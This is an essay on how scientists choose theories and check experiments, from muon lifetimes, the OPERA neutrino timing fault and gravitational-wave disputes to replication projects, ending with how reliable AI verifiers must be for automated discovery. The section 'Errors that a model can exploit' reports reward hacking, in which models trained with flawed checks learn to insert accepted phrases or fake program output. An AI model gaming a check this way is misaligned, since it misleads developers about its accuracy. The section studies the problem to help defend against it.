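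Physicists found a striking example of slow clocks in about 1940. Cosmic rays create unstable particles called muons high in the atmosphere. At rest, a muon lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average, long enough for light to travel about 660 metres. If a muon's motion made no difference to this, the share that survives a fall of 15 kilometres at nearly the speed of light would be

$$e^{-15000/660} \approx 1 \text{ in } 7 \text{ billion}$$

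With *γ* = 20, the muons' average range is 20 times as long and about a third survive, ignoring the energy they lose on the way. Bruno Rossi and his colleagues compared muon counts at different altitudes and found that fast muons last longer, as relativity predicts.

Nielsen thinks the muon result would have been a massive setback for Lorentz, who had died in 1928. It would certainly have been a setback for anyone who saw local time as only a mathematical convenience. But a supporter of the ether could say that moving through it slows every physical process, including the decay of muons, by exactly the factor *γ*. Herbert Ives took roughly this view. In 1938 he and G. R. Stilwell had measured the slowing of time in fast-moving hydrogen, and he regarded the result as support for the ether. The muon result therefore confirmed the equations without deciding between the two interpretations, and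 most physicists had chosen between them decades earlier.

### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn thought that scientists make such choices by applying shared values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He stressed that two scientists can hold the same values and still disagree, because they weigh them differently. The historical cases show a further difficulty, since each of the values has also favoured the wrong theory:

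| Value | Where it helped | Where it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Copernicus's better longitudes for the outer planets | Kaufmann's electrons, which seemed to refute Einstein |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Newton's laws against Tycho's system | Aristotle's physics against a moving Earth |
| Scope | Newton's account of planets, tides and falling bodies | Aristotle's physics, which linked falling bodies to a central Earth |
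| Simplicity | One moving Earth in place of separate adjustments for each planet | Copernicus's insistence on uniform circular motion |
| Fruitfulness | Einstein's route to general relativity | Newton's success with Neptune, which encouraged the search for Vulcan |

Consistency with accepted physics depends most obviously on the date. It counted heavily against Copernicus in 1543 and heavily in his favour after 1687, although his claim about the Earth's motion was the same. Fruitfulness is also a poor guide, because a judge in 1543 could only have guessed that Copernicus's theory would lead to Kepler's and Newton's.

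### Unification and novel prediction

Newton's theory is the best case for unification, because it links things that had seemed unrelated. But a theory can connect many facts and still be wrong. In 1596 Kepler proposed that there are exactly six planets because there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, and one fits in each gap between the planets' nested spheres. This explained the number of planets and, roughly, the sizes of their orbits. Astronomers later found more planets, and the solids have nothing to do with how many there are or how far they orbit from the Sun.

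With Newton's unification, anyone who had measured how fast things fall could calculate how strongly the Earth should pull on the Moon and compare this with the Moon's actual orbit. Kepler's solids led to few further tests of this kind, a difference that a judge could have checked. It therefore seems better to reward a theory for the measurements it connects than for the number of topics it covers.

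This is close to Zahar's and Worrall's standard for novel prediction, which correctly favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy. Under it, Darwin also gets credit for explaining facts that naturalists already knew. But it doesn't identify which part of a theory deserves the credit. In 1818 Siméon-Denis Poisson worked out from Fresnel's theory of light that a round object's shadow should have a bright spot at its centre. He thought this was absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. The prediction depended on light behaving as a wave, which was right, but Fresnel also believed, wrongly, that the wave travelled through an ether. A physicist who took the spot as evidence for the whole theory would have become more confident in the ether too.

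### Simplicity and overfitting

Scientists often treat simplicity as a matter of taste, but Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that it can improve predictions. Measurements always contain some error. A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit the errors as well as the real pattern, which is called overfitting, and it will then do worse on new measurements. Using a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, they estimate how well a theory will predict by starting with its fit to the existing data and subtracting a penalty for each adjustable number:

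$$\text{estimated predictive accuracy} = \log L - k$$

Here *L* is the probability of the data when the theory's adjustable numbers are set to fit the data best, and *k* is how many adjustable numbers it has. Suppose the true relationship behind ten noisy measurements is a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers. A curve with ten can pass through every point exactly. If the size of the noise is known, the curve's log *L* will typically be 4 higher than the line's, but its penalty is 8 higher, so the line scores better by 4.

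This explains why Copernicus's and Ptolemy's theories should be compared by how many numbers an astronomer can adjust independently, not by how many circles they use. Copernicus's theory uses the Earth's motion to account for part of every planet's apparent path, whereas Ptolemy's needs a separate adjustment for each planet. Forster and Sober use the example to argue that unified theories predict better for the same reason that simple ones do. Crupi draws a similar comparison with cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest.

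Even where scientists can calculate the score, it only estimates how well a theory will predict further observations of the same kind. A good score doesn't show that the theory will hold under very different conditions. The score also can't penalise a false belief that adds no adjustable numbers. Copernicus's and Tycho's theories would get the same score if they used equivalent orbits, and so would Lorentz's and Einstein's, which share the same equations.

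Copernicus is a difficult case for Patel's idea of building scientists' taste into AI systems. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre because he disliked arbitrary arrangements, and he rejected the equant because he disliked uneven motion, so much the same taste led to both his greatest success and his worst mistake. Nielsen objects more generally that scientists already apply the methods that worked before, so the problems that remain are usually ones where those methods fail. A model trained on past choices might therefore be good at recognising theories that resemble past successes, but least reliable when progress requires a new kind of theory.

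## Checking an experimental claim

Robert Hooke's parallax measurement and Walter Kaufmann's electron measurements both turned out to be wrong, yet a physicist who trusted Kaufmann in 1906 had good reason to reject Einstein's theory. Anyone comparing theories therefore has to check the experiments too, and it helps to do this in a sensible order.

Suppose the physician in the fever valley reports that her patients' temperatures average 40°C. A colleague can first calibrate her thermometer by testing it on something whose temperature he knows. Next he looks for known sources of error, such as patients who have just drunk hot tea. Then he checks the result's statistical strength by asking whether chance could have produced such a high average in so few patients. If the result passes these checks, another doctor can try to replicate it with her own patients and thermometer. Finally, someone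 can measure the fever by a different method, which is unlikely to share the thermometer's faults.

The early checks usually take little effort, and skipping them can make the later ones misleading. If a thermometer reads 2° too high, measuring a thousand patients gives a very precise average that is 2° too high. Physicists therefore often report two errors. The statistical error shrinks as they collect more data, but the systematic error, which comes from the instruments and assumptions, generally doesn't.

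### The faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to be travelling faster than light. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. These ones came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. Light would need about 2.4 thousandths of a second for the journey. Giudice, Sibiryakov and Strumia (2011), in *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino*, give the neutrinos' reported lead over light as

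$$60.7 \pm 6.9 \text{ (statistical)} \pm 7.4 \text{ (systematic)} \text{ nanoseconds}$$

If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds. The lead was six times this combined error, and particle physicists usually require only five to claim a discovery. Chance alone would produce such a large lead about once in a billion experiments. However, this calculation could include only the systematic errors the physicists knew about.

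There was already evidence against the claim. In 1987 detectors recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 166,000 light years away, roughly four hours before its light arrived. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The star's neutrinos had only about a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so the two results could both be right if only energetic neutrinos outrun light. But Giudice and colleagues pointed out that OPERA's own data showed no clear dependence on energy. In one sample, the more energetic half of the neutrinos had on average three times the energy of the other half, but their lead over light was similar, at 67 ± 18 nanoseconds compared with 53 ± 19.

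According to CERN, the OPERA team had spent many months looking for an instrumental error without finding one, and it invited other physicists to look too. One suspected source of error was the length of the original particle pulses. They lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team could only infer statistically when each neutrino had left. In November the team repeated the measurement with 3-nanosecond pulses. About 20 neutrinos gave the same result, which ruled out that error, but the repeat relied on the same clock.

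In December the team began to remeasure the delay in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's clock underground. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected) reports that the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February the team had traced this to a badly connected cable. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This delayed the clock, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The physicist Matt Strassler explains that the cable was an optical fibre that nobody had screwed all the way in, though the press often described it as a loose wire. The clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which had hidden part of the error. After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues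 found a lead of 6.5 nanoseconds, less than its statistical error of 7.4.

Data from two other detectors in the same laboratory supported this explanation. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes cross both OPERA and its neighbour LVD. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 of these crossings to compare the detectors' clocks, and dated the fault to between August 2008 and December 2011, which covers all the original neutrino data. ICARUS recorded only seven neutrinos from the short pulses, but because it had its own timing system, they were better evidence than the 16,111 that OPERA had timed with a faulty clock. Their average lead, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS* (2012), was 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 nanoseconds.

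CERN reported the suspected faults five months after the announcement. In June 2012, less than four months later, it announced that four experiments had found speeds consistent with that of light. The checking worked well, but it helped that few physicists believed the result. A fault of the same size in the opposite direction could have hidden a real lead of 60 nanoseconds, and physicists would have had much less reason to look for it.

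### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

OPERA's physicists could test their clock without knowing how fast neutrinos travel. In an earlier dispute, it was less clear how to tell a good instrument from a bad one. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should vibrate when a wave passes. To exclude local disturbances, he looked for moments when two widely separated bars vibrated together, and he reported about seven a day. Franklin writes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) that this rate was about a thousand times what physicists expected from general relativity. Six other experiments found no waves.

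The sociologist Harry Collins asked how physicists could know which gravitational-wave detectors were good. If strong waves reach the Earth, a good detector finds them, so Weber's was good and his critics' were not. If no such waves reach the Earth, a good detector finds nothing. But physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the waves were there. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

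Between 1972 and 1975, Collins interviewed physicists involved in the dispute over whether gravitational waves had been detected. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar notes on Collins's book, lists factors they considered when judging each other's work, including personality, nationality and the prestige of a university. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle whose results were valid. Feiten replies that physicists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

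Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks calibration breaks the circle. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. When they used Weber's preferred analysis method, they could not detect the pulses, and neither could he. Physicists can run this test without knowing whether gravitational waves exist.

Collins answers that the test assumes the artificial pulses resemble gravitational waves. One physicist objected at the time that an electrical pulse pushes one end of the bar, whereas a wave acts on all of it. Weber argued that real waves must last longer than his critics expected, because his method found more of them. A Cardiff University web page summarising Collins's work suggests that Weber could have defended his claim longer by rejecting the calibration.

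This is Duhem's problem again. Here the auxiliary assumption is that the pulse resembles the wave. As with the planets, scientists can test the assumption separately. Ronald Drever looked for the longer pulses and found none. Weber's critics also applied his method to their own data and found no waves.

Some of the evidence against Weber didn't depend on calibration. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave would cross the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, so he must have been finding coincidences in noise. His critics also accused him of adjusting the threshold for what counted as a signal until he got the best result. Richard Garwin and James Levine showed by computer simulation that this could create an apparent signal.

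By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argues that the evidence was ambiguous and that forceful publications, especially Garwin's, ended the dispute. He may be right about why it ended when it did, but the four-hour error alone was a good reason to distrust Weber's method. The argument is also limited because, as Franklin points out in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the case was not typical. In most physics experiments nobody seriously doubts that the calibration signal is adequate.

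### How LIGO met the difficulty

LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, in Louisiana and Washington State. Each works like Michelson's apparatus. A gravitational wave should stretch one of a detector's two perpendicular arms while it shortens the other. Physicists can imitate this effect by moving the mirrors very slightly.

In September 2010 a small group introduced an artificial signal without telling their colleagues. The others noticed it, analysed it for about six months and prepared a paper announcing a discovery before they learned that it was artificial. This tested whether the instrument could respond, which is all that calibration pulses test, and also whether the scientists could recognise the signal among the noise and agree on what it was.

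On 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that nobody had injected. It reached them 7 milliseconds apart, which is possible for a wave travelling at the speed of light because light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them. To estimate how often noise could produce such a match, the physicists shifted one detector's record in time and looked again for coincidences, which could now only be accidental. They estimated that an accidental match this good should occur less than once in 200,000 years. Weber had used time delays in the same way, but LIGO's signal was far stronger relative to the noise.

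Collins could still say that moving the mirrors is a fair test only if gravitational waves act as general relativity predicts. But by 2015 physicists had evidence for this prediction that didn't come from gravitational-wave detectors. Since the 1970s astronomers had been watching a pair of dense stars spiral towards each other at the rate expected if gravitational waves carry their energy away. In 2017 LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded waves from two such stars colliding. A satellite detected gamma rays from the same part of the sky 1.7 seconds later, and telescopes then found the glowing debris. A badly calibrated mirror can't produce gamma rays, so physicists now had independent evidence that the detectors worked.

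### How many accepted claims are true

Most experimental claims never get this much attention. In many fields, researchers accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The share of accepted claims that are false can be higher than 5%, although people often conclude that it can't.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true, so the base rate is 10%. Their tests have a power of 80%, meaning they detect 80% of real effects. The researchers accept 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones (5%). Of the 125 hypotheses they accept, only 80, or 64%, are true.

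Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate (here the power) and *f* the false-positive rate. The accepted true claims make up a share *bt* of all claims, and the accepted false ones make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so

$$\text{share of accepted claims that are true} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule with "the test accepted it" as the evidence. The same test does much worse when true hypotheses are rare:

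| Base rate | True claims accepted, per 1,000 tested | False claims accepted, per 1,000 tested | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

John Ioannidis's 2005 paper "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" made this kind of calculation famous. Its conclusion depends on base rates that nobody can measure directly, but the formula shows why surprising claims need stronger tests.

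The false-positive rate is often above 5%, because researchers can analyse their data in several ways and report only the analysis that gives a significant result. If someone tries five independent analyses of a false hypothesis, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If 1,000 hypotheses are tested this way at a base rate of 10%, about 204 of the 900 false ones would pass. Even if all 100 true ones passed, only a third of the accepted claims would be true. Weber's adjustable threshold could have misled him in much the same way.

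### The large replication projects

The formula needs a base rate, which researchers can investigate indirectly through replication projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 studies that had appeared in three psychology journals in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were also about half as large on average.

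The largest recent project is SCORE, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded and which began in 2019. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues published the replication results in Nature in April 2026, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across six disciplines, and tried to replicate those for which they could find a suitable team and enough resources. For some studies they recruited new participants, and for others they used existing data that the original researchers hadn't used. Other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began.

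The replications covered 274 claims from 164 papers. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By this measure, 55% of the claims succeeded, or 49% of the papers when each paper has equal weight. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but only 13 of the papers were about education. In psychology, 49% of 58 papers succeeded. This is higher than the 36% found by the 2015 project, but the two projects sampled different journals and years, so the difference doesn't show that psychology has improved.

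The result also depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got success rates from 29% to 75%. The most generous definition pools the original data with the new data, so a strong original result can outweigh a weak replication. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the new study's margin of error, so a replication can fail even by finding a larger effect.

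These figures are lower than the 10% example would suggest. If the replications detected nearly every real effect, they should have confirmed nearly all 80 true claims and about 2 of the 45 false ones, or about 66% of the total. A success rate near 50% could mean that the base rate was only about 5%, that flexible analysis let more false claims through, or that many effects were real but too small for the replications to detect. We can't tell which from the success rate alone.

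Rerunning the original analysis on the original data takes less work than a replication, but it often fails too. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final, cleaned datasets, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, largely because it was hard to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned and selected the data. Outsiders can't fully check the remaining results, though those results may still be correct.

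### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication in SCORE may not refute the original claim, even though the replications seem to have been very sensitive. Tyner and colleagues calculate a median power of 99.6%, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, and reported effects tend to be too large. In a small study, a modest effect may reach statistical significance only if chance exaggerates it, and journals prefer to publish significant results. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

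For the effect sizes that could be compared in this way, the median replication had 545 participants. A simple study of that size would almost never miss a correlation of 0.25, but it would miss a correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time. A failed replication is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim of the larger correlation. In the earlier example, 80 of the 125 accepted claims are true. If all the true ones involved correlations of 0.10, about 28 of them would fail to replicate, along with 43 of the 45 false ones. A failed replication would then lower the probability that a claim is true from 64% to about 40%. If the true correlations were all 0.25, a failure would lower it almost to zero.

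*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested SCORE's definitions of success in a numerical study and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Combining each pair, with corrections for possible bias in the original, gave estimates much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs still showed a statistically significant effect. Together with the replications' smaller effects, this suggests that exaggeration was more common than complete error.

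A replication can also fail because it tests something slightly different. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama to examine political behaviour. Someone repeating it now could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. If the replication fails, the original researchers can reasonably say that it used the wrong leader. But this narrows their claim, and as with Le Verrier's planets, they should say what new result would support the narrower version.

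Successful replications have a similar weakness, because two studies can share a faulty measure or a misleading interpretation. OPERA's November test replicated a false result. Repeating it a hundred times with the same clock would have reduced the statistical error but left the 73-nanosecond timing error in place, whereas ICARUS cast serious doubt on the result with only seven neutrinos.

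## Working out how reliable an AI system's feedback must be

Physicists took about nine months to settle one surprising claim about neutrinos. An AI system can propose thousands of claims in that time, but experts still check most hypotheses slowly and by hand. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that this imbalance now limits what AI can contribute to science.

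Making hypotheses cheaper to generate doesn't help much when most of the money is spent on checking them. If a hypothesis costs $1 to generate and $99 to check, $10,000 is enough to generate and check 100 hypotheses. If generating them became free, the same money would pay for 101.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) adds that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, because only fairly serious authors would go to the trouble. AI weakens that filter, but each person who checks a paper still has to work through its argument. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a recent example. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs also exist in a computer-checkable form,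 but the others may contain errors that mathematicians will have to find.

Better AI should make checking easier too, at least where checking consists of reasoning, but DeBardeleben argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Even where a program can do the checking, its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong.

### When true claims are rare

The calculation for published findings also applies to an AI system's hypotheses. Suppose one in 1,000 of the hypotheses is true, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 hypotheses, 100 are true and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 false ones. So only 90 of the 1,089 accepted hypotheses, or about 8%, are true.

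Odds make it easier to see what would improve this. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{odds that an accepted claim is true} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The odds that a claim is correct start at 1 to 999. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90, so about 8% of accepted claims are correct. Raising *t*, the share of correct claims that the verifier accepts, to 100% would increase this figure only to 9%, but cutting *f*, the share of incorrect claims that it accepts, to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

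A second check with the same rates multiplies the odds by 90 again if its errors are independent of the first one's. It accepts 81 of the 90 remaining true hypotheses and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 89% of what passes both checks is true. But the two checks together reject 19 of the original 100 true hypotheses.

Correlated errors can remove most of this gain. If the second verifier accepts a tenth of the false hypotheses that the first accepted, about 100 get through instead of 10, and the share of accepted hypotheses that are true falls to 45%. If it accepts half of them, the share falls to 14%. In both cases the second verifier may still accept only 1% of all false hypotheses, so testing each verifier separately wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer has to test the second verifier on the false hypotheses that the first accepted.

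DeBardeleben warns that agreement among several AI models can't establish that an idea is sound if they share training data and ways of failing. He doesn't measure how much this matters, but Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had one model judge the same mathematical solutions many times and rejected those with enough votes against them. Going from 16 votes to 64 didn't help. The scheme could reject 41.4% of the wrong solutions with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64, while losing at most 5% of the right ones. Extra votes estimate more precisely how likely the model is to reject a solution, but they don't correct its misunderstandings, just as repeating OPERA's measurement with the same clock didn't correct the timing error.

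### Learning from an unreliable verifier

When a developer uses a verifier for training, its acceptances become rewards. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer 0, and let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is correct. A correct answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so

$$\text{expected reward} = pt + (1-p)f = f + (t-f)\,p$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result. As long as *t* is greater than *f*, a model's expected reward rises with its accuracy. With the verifier above, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% raises the expected reward from 0.19 to 0.54. With a much worse verifier that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the same improvement raises it only from 0.44 to 0.52. The reward still favours accuracy, but the model needs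 many more attempts before the difference can be distinguished from noise. If *t* equals *f*, the reward carries no information about accuracy, and if *t* is less than *f*, training favours wrong answers.

A verifier can therefore be too unreliable for announcing discoveries but still be usable for training. Training also becomes harder, though, when right answers are rare. If the model is right once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a right one and about a 15% chance of containing a wrong one that the verifier accepts, so most rewards go to wrong answers. These mistaken rewards average out over enough attempts only if they are spread randomly among the wrong answers.

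A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random error by replacing each reward with (reward − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the first example, an accepted answer then earns about 1.11 and a rejected one about −0.01, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Cai and colleagues derive this correction by assuming that the error rates don't depend on what the answer looks like. They acknowledge that this is often untrue of real verifiers, and cite earlier work in which AI judges had false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that began by promising to solve the problem step by step.

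### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how marking errors affect a model's learning. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so the researchers could add errors deliberately and measure their effect. Moderate random error delayed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as with perfect marking. Rejecting right answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

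Some false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving, because after about 50 training steps nearly every attempt earned the reward. Progress also stopped early when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write something resembling a Python program and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

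These are examples of reward hacking, since the models scored well by exploiting flaws in the check. This didn't require any intent to cheat, because training makes any behaviour that earns a high reward more common.

The false-positive rate, *f*, is no longer fixed in the formula. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and one attempt in 1,000 is wrong but contains a phrase that the verifier always accepts. Before training, this raises *f* only from 1% to about 1.1%. But an attempt with the phrase gets a reward of 1, while ordinary attempts average 0.277. Even a model that was always right would average only 0.9, because the verifier rejects a tenth of right answers. Training therefore favours the phrase at every level of accuracy, and as the phrase spreads, *f* rises towards 100%.

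For this reason, an error rate measured before training can't show that a verifier is safe to use. Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. They also found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse. Accepting them on both sides gave a higher error rate but only made progress stop early.

The models in these experiments were small and the flaws were easy to find. A flaw that a model never finds does much less harm, and a planted flaw that was practically impossible to exploit only delayed learning. It is therefore hard to predict from the results how often real verifiers will fail, but they do show what to look for. A developer should keep comparing a sample of accepted answers with a more reliable check throughout training, instead of measuring the verifier once.

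A developer also can't take a rising test score as proof that the verifier works. Cornelio and colleagues cite studies in which models improved on benchmarks even with random rewards, which the formula doesn't predict. They say gains from this kind of training depend on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang in which randomised answer keys completely ruined performance.

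### How accepted errors affect later rounds

An automated research system may also train its model on the results it has accepted. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models this process mathematically. In each round, a model generates a batch of candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system adds these to its store of results and retrains the model on that store.

They prove that such a system will eventually find every true result in a finite domain if its store starts without errors and four conditions hold:

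- The system never loses a true result that it has found.
- The model keeps a large enough chance of generating each true result it hasn't yet found.
- The verifier accepts every true result with at least some fixed probability.
- The verifier never accepts a false result.

Under the last two conditions, false acceptances are much worse than false rejections. A verifier that rejects 99% of true results only slows the search, but a single false acceptance leaves a permanent error in the store.

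The risk of such errors grows as the search succeeds. Let *m* be the chance that a candidate is true and new, and *u* the chance that it is false. The remaining candidates repeat true results that the system already has. When repeats within a batch are rare,

$$\text{false share of new acceptances} \approx \frac{fu}{tm + fu}$$

This is the accepted-claims formula without the repeats. With the same verifier as before, and with half of all candidates false, it gives:

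| Chance that a candidate is true and new | False share of new acceptances | Highest *f* that keeps the false share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The system finds the easy results first, so new ones become rarer, and a verifier that was good enough at first eventually adds mostly errors.

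Retraining can then make an early error worse. A system looking for the cause of the valley's fever might wrongly accept marsh air in its first round. If each retraining doubles the odds of proposing marsh air rather than a mosquito, 20 rounds multiply those odds by about a million. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that under this kind of retraining the system may never find some results it could have proposed at the start. Their remedy is to pull every update back towards a fixed starting point, such as the original model. The system can then still propose the mosquito if the original model could have, but this doesn't remove marsh air from the store.

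The proofs rely on strong simplifications. The retraining rule acts directly on the probabilities of candidates and doesn't describe how a neural network changes. The theory treats discoveries as separate items that a model can draw from a space, which leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a problem. It also omits correlated errors and delays in checking. It guarantees that the system eventually finds everything, but doesn't estimate how long that would take.

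Another limitation is that the system never retracts an accepted result, although scientists do. A developer could remove some errors by regularly retesting the stored results, but she would need a different kind of check to catch errors that the verifier makes consistently. The contamination calculation depends on few of these simplifications and seems the most useful part of the theory for someone designing a system.

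### Spending scarce expert time

A verifier whose acceptances are 92% false can still be very useful if experts review what it accepts. Without it, they would have to read 1,000 hypotheses for each true one. With it, they read about 12. In general,

$$\text{reviews per true claim found} = 1 + \frac{(1-b)f}{bt}$$

Nie and colleagues use this formula to define one-sided verification. The developer decides what share of correct solutions she is willing to lose, such as 5%, and then looks for the verifier that rejects the most wrong ones within that limit. Overall accuracy would be a poor goal, because if only one solution in 1,000 is correct, a verifier that rejected everything would be 99.9% accurate.

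Their method separates searching for errors from confirming them, on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding out whether anything is wrong. A model first splits a solution into parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. It then judges each suspected error 16 times, deciding each time whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of confirming votes that any one error receives, and the method rejects the solution if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

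They tested this on mathematical solutions whose correctness was already known, using fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability. With the model gpt-oss-120b, and a limit of 5% on lost right solutions, the shares of wrong solutions rejected were:

| Test set | Voting on whole solutions | Separate error search | Error search with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition (108 solutions) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
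| Hard2Verify (200 solutions) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof, research level (94 solutions) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The separate search left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read on average than voting did, or 57% fewer after extra training of the model that confirms errors.

In these comparisons, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, which can make a method look better than it is. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 other right solutions. The method still rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and only 2 of 50 right ones, while voting rejected none of either. But rejecting 2 of 50 right solutions is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 14%, so a developer who must lose no more than 5% of right solutions would need a larger sample.

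The false-positive rates are also far above the 1% in the earlier example. If only one solution in 1,000 were right, experts would have to review about 650 solutions to find each right one with voting at its Putnam rates, about 310 with the separate search, and about 110 with the trained version. That is a large reduction, but experts would still spend nearly all their time on wrong solutions. The method is more practical with a better generator. If one solution in ten were right, experts would review about four solutions for each right one with the separate search, compared with seven with voting.

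An expert's time is probably better spent on specific objections than on whole solutions, though Nie and colleagues tested this advantage on models rather than people. Their method found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts then confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after corrections. To save time, Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper, so that reviewers don't each have to reconstruct it.

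Experts should also spend some of their time checking a random sample of rejected claims, to estimate how many true ones the verifier rejects. Cai and colleagues automate a similar check by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

The right balance between false acceptances and false rejections depends on how accepted claims are used. If an expert reads them, a false acceptance wastes some of her time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery, so one-sided verification makes sense. If they go straight into the next round of training, a false acceptance can keep doing harm, so a stricter check is safer even though it rejects more true claims.

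### Comparing the kinds of feedback

Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single method can verify every scientific claim. Formal proof comes closest to meeting NOVA's requirement of no false acceptances, but Cornelio and colleagues note that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms to prove things from. Judgement is the only kind of feedback that directly addresses whether a result is new and important.

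Combining different kinds is more likely to produce independent errors than using one kind twice. The table gives typical properties of each, which vary a lot between tasks:

| Feedback | Delay | Cost | Main errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Often seconds or minutes once the proof is in a formal language | Low for each check, but translating a proof can take a lot of work | Almost no false proofs pass, but the formal statement may differ from the intended one | Every case of the formal statement |
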